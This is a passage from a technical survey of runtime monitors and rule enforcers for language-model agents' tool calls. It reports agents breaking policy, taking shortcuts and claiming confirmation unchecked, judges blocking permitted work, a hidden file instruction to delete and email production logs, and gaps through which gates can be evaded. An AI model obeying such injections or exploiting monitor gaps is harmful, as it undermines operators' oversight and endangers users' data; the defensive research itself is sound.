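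A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact found no risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial controller then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treated the unrecorded actions as unknown and forbade about 4% of the 96 state-action pairs, and the adversarial controller never caused harm. Forbidding every pair with fewer than ten records was equally safe but ruled out 80% of the pairs.

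They then put language models from the open-weight Qwen2.5 family behind this shield without recomputing it. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, the first file the model read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The shield blocked forbidden calls and let the model try again, up to a fourth consecutive refusal, which ended the task. Five of the seven controllers had these results, where temperature sets how randomly a model chooses its words:

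| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 shielded episodes. With 95% confidence, each controller's rate of harm is at most about 2%, and the average rate is at most 0.29%. Without the shield, the attack succeeded against the largest model in 31 of 39 cases at temperature 0. The 3-billion-parameter model completed more tasks with the shield, because after a refusal it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

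These models are small, but a more capable one would be limited to the same permitted actions. The greater danger is that it would exploit a gap in the assumptions, such as a harmful file path that the action types don't distinguish from harmless ones. The file-system test also provides little evidence about the probabilistic part of the method, because the certified risk was zero to two decimal places and the shield worked much like a few ordinary rules on the order of actions. The method's contribution there was to derive those rules from the list of facts and from logs of normal work.

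Baheri and Wei also tested the first assumption by checking whether the previous state helped to predict the next one. It didn't help for any of the 15 pairs in the file system that had enough data. After they deleted the fact that records confirmation, it helped for 4 of 7. The test can show that a list of facts is inadequate, but passing it doesn't prove that the list is adequate, because the next state may depend on states further back, or the dependence may involve states that don't appear in the logs.

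Baheri and Wei name *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) as the closest earlier work. It also computes a shield from sets of possible probabilities and guarantees a limit on the probability of harm with a chosen confidence, and its shield permits exactly the safe strategies within its model. But it draws a set number of samples for each state-action pair from a simulator, whereas Baheri and Wei use whatever data an agent happened to log.

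### Predicting a particular agent's behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, takes the opposite approach and models the agent itself. It also reduces each situation to a few facts, but it learns a Markov chain, which has no separate actions and records only how often one state follows another when this agent is acting. In the paper's household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the chain gives that step a probability of 17%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and enforcement methods, found no work in its collection besides ProbGuard that treats safety as a matter of probability.

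During a run, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. For example, if a rule forbids leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, ProbGuard can warn the agent as it prepares to leave.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI:

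| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but the agent could ignore them, and about one task in seven still ended badly. In driving simulations, ProbGuard predicted every violation. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms, though some warnings came only a hundredth of a second before the violation. It raised false alarms in 75% of safe scenarios at a threshold of 50%, and in all of them at 70%.

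A theorem limits the error in the method's predicted probability if there are enough recorded runs. For the household tasks, it requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The experiments used 30 per task, so the theorem does not guarantee the accuracy of their predictions, although the results show that the predictions were useful.

Wang and colleagues describe ProbGuard as independent of how an agent chooses its actions, and the software can monitor any agent whose states it can observe. However, the probabilities it learns depend on the agent's behavior. A new model, a different prompt or an instruction hidden in a file can change that behavior, and the learned chain then no longer describes the agent. In Baheri and Wei's file-system comparison, a certificate computed for the logging agent alone correctly showed that this agent posed no risk, but an adversary behind the same shield caused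 harm in every trial.

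## From rules on single tool calls to rules on their order, 2023 to 2025

Most early rule enforcers for language-model agents had no model of the environment. Their developers worked on the more basic problem of turning rules stated in English into conditions that a program can check.

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) did this for household robots in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. A designer writes constraints in English. One example, that the robot must turn on the coffee machine before it picks up the book, has the same form as R1. A language model translates each constraint into LTL, an expert checks the formula, and a program combines all the formulas into one automaton. The automaton checks each action that the robot's language model proposes. If the action would break a constraint, the system discards it, explains the violation in English and prompts the model for another.

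The researchers tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks in simulated homes, with one to five constraints per task. In one set of tests the constraints concerned only the order of entering rooms, and in the other they also covered objects:

| Agent | Rooms: safe | Rooms: successful | Objects: safe | Objects: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 54% | 100% | 62% | 96% |
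| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Translation errors lowered success as well as safety, because the robot had to obey constraints that nobody had intended. On a real robot with up to ten constraints, Safety Chip again prevented every violation. An agent with the constraints in its prompt stayed safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five constraints, and in none of the runs with more than five.

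Safety Chip also checks the robot's decision to stop, which lets it handle duties like R4. In one run, the constraints required the robot to visit the television and put the mail on the office table after shelving a book. The robot tried to stop right after shelving the book, and Safety Chip refused until it had done both. It then refused again because the robot had passed through the hallway and so also had to visit a statue. The method works only if the robot can still carry out its duties, since the automaton can't carry them out itself. It also needs correct information about the world. In the simulated homes, Safety Chip read the position and state of every object directly from the simulator.

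### Rails and privileges

Rules for software agents were mostly simpler. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presented a toolkit with which developers write dialogue flows that specify how a chatbot should continue after a certain kind of message. A flow imposes an order, but a language model decides which kind of message the user has sent and improvises the next step if no flow fits. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

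*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), checks tool calls without a language model. Its rules allow or forbid a call according to the tool's name and arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Earlier tool calls affect Progent's decisions only through changes to its rules. After a tool call, a language model may propose an update to these rules. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then checks whether the update would allow any new call. If it would, the update needs approval from a person or a preset rule. Otherwise, Progent applies it at once.

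Progent could enforce R1 by starting with a policy that does not permit payments. The updater could then propose allowing payment of invoice 17 once someone has approved it. For R5, the updater could withdraw permission to send after the assistant opens a confidential file. Progent would apply this restriction immediately, but nothing guarantees that the language model would propose it, because the solver only prevents the policy from becoming looser without approval.

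### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed a small rule language in *AgentSpec*. Each rule has a trigger, a list of predicates to check, and an enforcement action. This rule makes an agent ask before it sends money to anyone outside the user's family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to make a transfer, AgentSpec evaluates the predicates. If all of them are true, it carries out the enforcement action, which here is to ask the user. Other enforcement actions are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. An action, a change in the environment, or the end of the task can trigger a rule.

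The language has no operators such as *before* or *since*. The formal definition makes a predicate a function of the user's request and the agent's whole trajectory so far. However, it specifies that checking a rule triggered by an action requires only the current state and the proposed action, and that checking a rule triggered by a state change requires only the current state. An earlier event therefore matters only if the current state reflects it. For example, a robot in the tests planned to fill a mug, find a laptop and pour. The "pour" step doesn't name a target, so the rule against pouring water on laptops depends on what the robot found one step earlier.

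Developers can get around this limit because predicates are ordinary Python functions. The predicates that AgentSpec generates with a language model receive the whole trajectory, so a rule for R1 could use a predicate `!invoice_approved` that searches the trajectory for an approval. But the Python code would then contain the temporal part of the rule, and whoever writes that code would have to get the order of events right without help from AgentSpec's rule language.

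The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent:

- **Code execution.** An agent tried to run code in response to 422 of 750 risky prompts, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Another 58 programs came from two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the flaw that the prompt had asked for. Without these, the rules flagged 91%.
- **Household robots.** Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With it, the robot carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%.
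- **Driving.** The car obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken the law or become stuck.

Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average. For the code and robot tests, the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks they then tested. The results therefore show that the language can express suitable rules, but not how well those rules would handle unfamiliar risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, the rules caught 87% of risky programs that were not among its examples and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of its rules for the robot banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering houseplants.

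### When every call looks harmless

A rule about a single call fails when the harm comes from a combination of calls. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and finally to free disk space by deleting all ZIP files. The last step destroys the only remaining copy. *STAC* contains 483 cases in which every call except the last is harmless on its own, and it concludes that defences must consider whole sequences of actions and their cumulative effects.

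A rule over the history can forbid an agent to delete an archive if the agent has already deleted a file that the archive contains. This is narrower than a ban on deleting ZIP files, which would also block ordinary clean-ups. To apply the rule, the gate has to work out which archives the last call would delete, because the call specifies only the extension ".zip". Someone also has to anticipate this way of losing a file and write the rule.

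*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applied rules about the order of tool calls to a demonstration system in which a main agent answers questions about the weather and hands greetings and farewells to two other agents. Under one rule, the first tool call after a handover to the greeting agent had to be the greeting, and the second had to return control to the main agent. A large language model followed all the rules in ten test runs. When a much smaller model controlled the greeting and farewell agents, some of the ten runs broke the rules. The software reported these violations but did not block them.

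### Agent-C's rules

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that does block them, called Agent-C, in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Its trace records the name, arguments and output of each tool call, as well as selected facts about the tools' data just before the call. Five kinds of statement describe the calls, where P and Q are tools and φ stands for a condition:

| Statement | Meaning |
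|---|---|
| forall(P, φ) | every call to P satisfies φ |
| exists(P, φ) | at least one call to P satisfies φ |
| before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | for every call to P that satisfies φ₁, there is an earlier call to Q that satisfies φ₂ |
| after(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | for every call to P that satisfies φ₁, there is a later call to Q that satisfies φ₂ |
| seq(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | the trace contains a call to P that satisfies φ₁ and a later call to Q that satisfies φ₂ |

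The condition φ₂ can compare the two calls, and "and", "or" and "not" combine statements into larger rules. In this style, R1 becomes:

```
before(
  pay(invoice=i, amount=a), True,
  f:approve(invoice=j), i == j && output(f) == "approved"
)
```

"True" means that the rule applies to every payment. The last line requires an earlier approval request for the same invoice, with a positive answer. Agent-C translates this into a formula of first-order logic about positions in the trace:

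∀t (tool(t) = pay → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ tool(t′) = approve ∧ invoice(t′) = invoice(t) ∧ output(t′) = "approved"))

In words, for every position t with a payment, some earlier position t′ has an approval of the same invoice.

Agent-C's language can't add up amounts over a trace, so R2 needs an extra condition on each payment that calls a function, supplied by the developer of the payment tool, to check the day's total in the company's records. If revocation is permanent and the software records it as a tool call, R3 is the negation of seq(revoke, True, send, True). If the user can restore access, R3 has to forbid sending after a revocation unless the user has since restored access. Each statement in the language relates only two calls, so none can express this directly, and the developer would again need a function that looks up whether the assistant currently has access. R4 can be written directly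 as after(pay(invoice=i), True, receipt(invoice=j), i == j).

Rules about three calls can also go wrong. Suppose the company wants a supplier check, then an approval, then a payment. Writing this rule as two *before* statements, one for each pair of neighbouring steps, would forbid an approval without a supplier check even when no payment follows. Kamath and colleagues point out that such combinations are stricter than the intended rule.

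### Checking a call as the model writes it

For open-weight models, which developers can run on their own computers, Agent-C controls how the model writes a tool call:

1. The model writes the name of the tool and then the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C erases it and the model tries again.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules need and adds the call to a copy of the trace.
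3. It combines this trace and the rules into one formula and passes it to Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 searches for a continuation of the trace that eventually ends and satisfies all the rules.
4. If Z3 finds a continuation, the call goes ahead. If it doesn't, Agent-C erases the whole call and samples a new one, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.
5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's prompt and continues from there.

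Suppose the trace contains approve(17) and pay(17, €400), and the assistant proposes pay(18, €250). R1 requires an approval of invoice 18 at one of the two earlier positions, but the formula already fixes both as actions on invoice 17. No continuation can satisfy R1, so Agent-C rejects the payment.

This kind of sampling requires probabilities that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal, so with those models Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts the model again. The guarantee is the same, because both versions run the solver only on a complete call. An ordinary gate between the model and its tools could do this too. Controlling the sampling mainly shortens the output and helps the model recover. With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, it reduced the average output on retail tasks from 600 to 359 tokens (word fragments) per model run and raised task success from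 37% to 42%.

Rules that refer only to the past, such as R1, do not need a solver, because a monitor like MonPoly can check them from its tables. The solver is useful for *after*, *exists* and *seq*, where compliance depends on later calls. But Z3 accepts any continuation that satisfies the rules, whether or not the environment would allow it. If the receipt tool is broken, Agent-C still permits a payment that needs a receipt, because a trace with a receipt is logically possible. A shield with a model of the tool's failures could block the payment.

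No solver can handle every rule, because a rule's conditions can add and multiply whole numbers, and no program can decide for every equation of this kind whether it has a solution. Kamath and colleagues give Z3 two minutes per check. Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 has found a continuation, so it refuses the call if Z3 runs out of time. This preserves soundness but can block a compliant call.

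### What the theorem guarantees

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules and Agent-C returns another tool call, the trace still complies after that call. Agent-C returns a call only after Z3 has found a compliant continuation. Otherwise, it returns the error message, which no rule mentions. Adding the tool's output to the trace can't cause a violation, because rules may refer only to the outputs of earlier calls. By induction, every session that ends normally complies with the rules, whatever the language model proposes.

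While a session is open, "complies" means only that some continuation would satisfy the rules. A session with an unapproved payment can't comply, but missing receipts count as a violation only when the session ends. If the assistant tries to finish without writing them, Agent-C ends the session and marks it as an error, an outcome the theorem about complete sessions does not cover. Agent-C therefore detects this violation but doesn't prevent it, whereas Safety Chip sends the robot back to finish its duties.

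For the theorem, Kamath and colleagues also assume that the facts about the tools' data are consistent and that no other process changes them. In an office, a colleague might withdraw an approval or make a payment that counts towards the same cap after Agent-C's check but before the assistant's payment.

### Results in customer service

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations in which one language model plays a customer and another plays the service agent. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a policy document. Retail agents, for example, must identify customers before helping them and may send a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

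The researchers wrote these policies as rules for Agent-C and for AgentSpec. They also tested DynaGuard, a judge that reads the policy in English and decides whether the agent is following it. In the table, a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it and also conformed to the policy:

| Model | Safeguard | Retail: conformed | Retail: success | Airline: conformed | Airline: success |
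|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
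| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both leading models in 2025, each broke the rules in more than a quarter of airline tasks. The researchers did not test AgentSpec or DynaGuard with these two models. With two smaller Qwen3 models, Agent-C again achieved 100% conformance, and its success rate was higher than AgentSpec's except with Qwen3-32B on airline tasks.

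Part of the gain in success comes from the definition, which counts a task as a success only if the model also conformed to the rules. Unrestricted Qwen3-32B conformed in only 37.7% of retail tasks, so its success rate could not have been higher than that. Agent-C's success rate of 53.3% still shows that refusing calls did not stop the model from completing tasks. In one task, Qwen3-8B tried to open an order before identifying the customer. After Agent-C refused, the model identified the customer and completed the task. DynaGuard let the same model open the order without identifying the customer, then blocked so many other calls that the task failed.

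AgentSpec's weaker results depend on how the researchers wrote its rules as well as on the language itself. In one case, the agent identified a customer correctly and then tried to open someone else's order. Kamath and colleagues argue that AgentSpec cannot express rules about the tools' data, but its predicates are Python functions, which could look up the order's owner in a database.

Agent-C also made sessions longer. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 409 under AgentSpec and 333 without a safeguard.

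The researchers added 17 retail and 17 airline scenarios in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. In one, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to PayPal and threatens to complain if the agent refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its prompt but still attempted the refund. Without a safeguard, it did what the customer wanted, in breach of the policy, in 29% of the retail scenarios, and GPT-5 did so in 4%. With Agent-C, no agent did so in any scenario.

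### What 100% conformance measures

Agent-C gets a perfect conformance score because it refuses every call that would break its rules, and the score measures whether the finished trace follows those same rules. A lower score would have revealed a bug in the software or an error in the proof. The 0% harm rate adds little, because the researchers count harm only when the agent also breaks the policy. Neither figure shows that the rules prevent everything the company wants to prevent.

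Some of the rules are weaker than the policy. The policy permits refunds to an existing gift card, but the rule Kamath and colleagues give accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". The rule could therefore accept a card that doesn't exist, although the refund tool might still reject it.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the English policy. Qwen3-8B again conformed in 100% of retail tasks and had the same success rate as with the hand-written rules. In the printed examples, the hand-written rule requires that before the agent opens a customer's profile, it has successfully checked that customer's identity, but the generated rule accepts a successful check for any customer. The agent could therefore identify one person and open another's profile, even though the policy forbids helping with another customer's account.

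Other parts of the policy concern the conversation. Retail agents must not invent information or give subjective recommendations, and airline agents may not offer compensation unless the customer complains and asks for it. Agent-C's trace contains only tool calls. Its rules can restrict the call that issues compensation but not what the agent writes to the customer, so an agent could promise a refund within an hour and still conform perfectly.

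The policy also requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes an order. To make the confirmation visible in the trace, the researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records that the customer has agreed. The agent calls this tool itself, so if it does so without asking, or misreads the customer's answer, Agent-C still finds the required record and permits the change. R1 would have the same weakness if the office assistant could record an approval on its own. To avoid this, the approval tool should send the invoice to a manager and return the manager's answer.

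## One specification for many agents, 2026

Kamath and colleagues were able to apply the same rules to several language models because the rules refer only to tool calls. A company can therefore write a policy once, test it on old logs, and keep it when it replaces the model. Three systems from 2026 develop this idea. AgentLTL uses one set of rules to grade, block and train agents, ContrAgent separates what an agent must do from what its environment must supply, and Amazon's Dogwood language brings rules about past actions to a commercial cloud service.

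### Grading, blocking and training

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give every rule a weight and score a trace by the share of the total weight that it satisfies:

score = 1 − (weight of violated rules) / (weight of all rules)

Suppose R1 has weight 4, and R2 and R3 each have weight 3. An assistant that breaks only R1 scores 0.6. The score is the same whether it makes one unapproved payment or ten, because each rule counts as either satisfied or violated on the whole trace.

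To block calls during a run, AgentLTL adds the proposed call to the trace so far and refuses the call if the extended trace permanently violates a rule. It checks every rule that some finite prefix can permanently violate, and leaves rules such as R4 for the final score. It also checks a rule that combines R1 and R4, but can enforce only the R1 part during the run.

The language has the future operators of LTL, variables that range over values in the trace, and built-in tests, such as whether the agent called a tool and with which arguments. The paper's appendix defines these tests over the whole trace, wherever they appear in a formula. The formula G (called(pay) → F called(receipt)) is therefore true even if the only receipt came before the payment. The built-in test for order compares only the first calls to two tools, so an approval of invoice 17 would count as approval for a later payment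 of invoice 18. To write R1 or R4 correctly, a developer has to supply a function that receives the current position in the trace, much like the Python predicates in AgentSpec.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, which required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools had uninformative names such as `tool_a` and performed simple arithmetic. A program carried out each procedure to produce a reference trace and derived the rules from it. Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings:

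- **No gate.** The model runs freely, and AgentLTL scores the finished trace.
- **Block and warn.** The gate refuses a violating call but lets it through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged.
- **Soft block.** The gate also refuses repeated calls, and it ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

The average compliance scores were:

| Model | No gate | Block and warn | Soft block |
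|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning helped five models and slightly hurt two. Soft blocking gave three models their lowest score. No model reached a score of 1 with either gate, partly because the rules also require particular calls, and a gate that blocks wrong calls can't make the model produce the required ones. Ending a run early leaves more of those calls missing.

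These gates also had the advantage of rules taken from a trace of the correct solution, which an office gate would lack because nobody has such a trace for an open-ended task.

Most violations concerned the order of calls. Without a gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score but answered correctly in only 43% of runs. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many violations come from models taking shortcuts, such as making several calls at once when the procedure requires them one after another.

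The score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simplified tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the training method made the better attempts more likely. Half of the reward was the compliance score, a quarter depended on the answer, and a quarter on similarity to the reference trace. The tests included procedures and tool names that the model had not seen in training:

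| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New procedures (39 tasks) | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| New tool names (39 tasks) | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

On the full benchmark, the model made about 9 calls per task after training, down from 51. The gains on new procedures and names suggest that it learned more than fixed sequences of calls. However, the reward combined three terms, so these results don't show how much the compliance score contributed. The trained model still broke many rules, so a company would also need the gate.

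AgentLTL can also check whether the trace supports an answer. One rule requires every file path, identifier and number in the final answer to appear in a tool call's result. Qwen3.5-397B correctly answered about half of the questions about 16 software projects, but none of its answers satisfied the rule, apparently because it had answered from memory. When the prompt told it to use only retrieved evidence, a few answers satisfied the rule, but most of these were refusals, which pass because they contain nothing to check.

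### Contracts between an agent and its environment

A violated rule doesn't show who is at fault. If the approval service wrongly reports that a manager approved an invoice, the assistant may pay it despite following the procedure.

In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a *contract* with two temporal formulas. The *assumption* states what the environment must supply, and the *guarantee* states what the agent must do while the assumption holds. For R1, the assumption could be that every approval comes from an authorized manager, and the guarantee could be that approval precedes payment. A session satisfies the contract if it satisfies the guarantee or violates the assumption.

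The formulas consist of predicates that a program can evaluate without a language model. Structural predicates test, for example, whether the agent calls a certain tool, whether an argument or result matches a text pattern, or whether the caller holds a permission. Numeric predicates compare a quantity, such as an amount or a number of calls, with a fixed limit. An assumption may use only predicates that the environment determines, such as those about tool results, user input and permissions. Basin, Jugé and colleagues similarly distinguish events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe.

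One contract in the paper requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. Suppose an approval is on record and the agent proposes a refund of $50. ContrAgent evaluates the predicates on the proposed call, finds that the amount is over the limit, and rejects the call. It then removes the call from the trace and reverses any change to its counters. The automata stay finite because the counters are kept separate from them.

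In theory, each contract compiles to two automata, one for each formula. The software instead stores what remains of each formula and rewrites it after every event. After a payment, for example, G (pay → F receipt) becomes the same formula plus the pending obligation "F receipt". If a guarantee simplifies to "false", ContrAgent reports a violation. The work per event doesn't grow with the length of the trace, whereas Agent-C solves a formula about the whole trace at every call. However, rewriting doesn't expose every contradiction immediately, so ContrAgent may report a violation later than a full automaton would.

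ContrAgent applies the four-valued verdicts to both formulas and combines the results into one verdict on the contract:

- **IDLE**: the trace has permanently violated the assumption.
- **FAIL**: the trace has permanently violated the guarantee but not the assumption.
- **ACTIVE**: neither has happened, though a duty may still be open.

Before a library of contracts goes into use, ContrAgent checks whether a single trace could satisfy all their assumptions and guarantees. If none could, it looks for the smallest groups of contracts that conflict. The check can miss conflicts that arise only after certain events. For example, it can miss the conflict between R4 and a ban on receipts after revocation, because a session without payments satisfies both.

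### Open duties and finished traces

ContrAgent handles duties in two ways, depending on whether they have a deadline. If a rule requires a log entry to be the next action after a payment, ContrAgent prompts the agent for the entry as soon as it allows the payment, and rejects any other action. R4 has no deadline, so its contract stays ACTIVE while a receipt is missing. When the session ends, ContrAgent sends the agent a message about each open duty, and the verdict becomes FAIL if the agent still doesn't fulfil it. Agent-C instead ends such a session with an error.

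Companies can also run the contracts on recorded sessions. Xiao and colleagues prove that the gate's verdict and the later verdict agree if the guarantee is a safety property and the finished trace satisfies the assumption. Under these conditions, the final verdict is FAIL if and only if the verdict on some prefix was FAIL. The proof has two directions:

1. If the finished trace violates the guarantee, some prefix has already violated it permanently. That prefix can't have permanently violated the assumption, because the finished trace satisfies it. The verdict on the prefix is therefore FAIL.
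2. If some prefix has permanently violated the guarantee, every continuation violates it too, including the finished trace.

The condition on the assumption is necessary. Suppose a contract assumes that the accounting system never goes offline during the session. The assistant makes an unapproved payment at step 5, and the system goes offline at step 9. The verdict at step 5 is FAIL, but the payment doesn't count as a violation in the final verdict because the environment broke the assumption.

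This agreement lets a company replay old sessions to find calls that a new contract would have blocked. The replay can't show what the agent would have done after a call was blocked.

### Tests of ContrAgent

Two of the paper's three authors, Xiao and Liu, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, the company behind the open-source enforcement software that ContrAgent is derived from. The company therefore has an interest in the results.

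The first benchmark, SOPBench, tests whether customer-service agents follow written operating procedures. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks in each of seven domains, such as banking and healthcare, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action did not go through:

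| Safeguard | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the judge blocked many permitted actions. For procedures with ten or more constraints, success fell to 18% with the prompt but was 100% with ContrAgent. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% with the prompt. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98% with the same contracts, though its success fell to 68%.

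In a replay of recorded SOPBench sessions from 23 models, the same contracts detected only about 75% of the unsafe sessions, although they flagged fewer than 1% of safe sessions for 19 of the models. Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed sessions to requirements that the contracts did not cover. The 98% safety rate in the live test therefore doesn't show that the contracts capture the procedures completely.

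For the other three benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues applied contracts to recorded sessions. On AgentDojo, the contracts blocked a call with external effects if its target came from a tool result, the user had not mentioned it, and the task did not require it. Across 22 models, this reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. The list of targets that each task required came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company would not have. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because they only changed the agent's reply. A version with contracts learned from recorded attacks did better, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on the same attacks.

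R-Judge is a benchmark of 571 records of agents behaving safely or unsafely. ContrAgent's F1 score on it was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. ContrAgent's contracts came from the benchmark's own list of risks.

The last benchmark, τ²-bench, is a successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.7 reached the correct outcome in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but on each of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. In nearly all its successful sessions, it broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When Xiao and colleagues excluded that rule, the share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

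The median time to check a call against the contracts was at most 0.6 milliseconds in every benchmark, and 99% of checks took less than 1.4 milliseconds. A classifier or a language model used as a filter on AgentDojo takes roughly 50 to 500 milliseconds.

### Amazon's temporal policies

In *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a gateway between agents and their tools that checks every request against rules in a language called Cedar. Cedar rules apply to each request separately. In August 2026, AWS added *temporal policies*, written in Dogwood, a new open-source language that also accepts every Cedar rule. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood's core is a subset of MFOTL, the logic MonPoly uses.

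The gateway records a `request` event for an authorized call, a `response` event when the tool succeeds, and an `error` event when the gateway denies the call or the tool fails. Rules can refer to these events with four operators, which AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* illustrates:

- **formerly within** a period: a matching event occurred during that period.
- **p since within** a period **q**: q occurred during that period, and p has held since then.
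- **count**: the number of matching events.
- **sum**: the total of a field, such as an amount, over matching events.

R1 becomes a permission that depends on an earlier approval of the same invoice:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"pay", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"approve"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.invoice: context.input.invoice,
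    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The word `context` refers to the current request, so the second condition compares the two invoice numbers. The company also needs a rule that permits approval requests, because the gateway denies anything that no rule permits.

With a cap of €1,000, R2 becomes:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"pay", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
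    (sum euros for (euros: Long), (step: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"pay"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: euros
        } && tp(step)))) == spent
    && spent >= 1000
};
```

The sum includes the current request. The variable `step` records when each payment occurred, so two payments of the same amount count separately.

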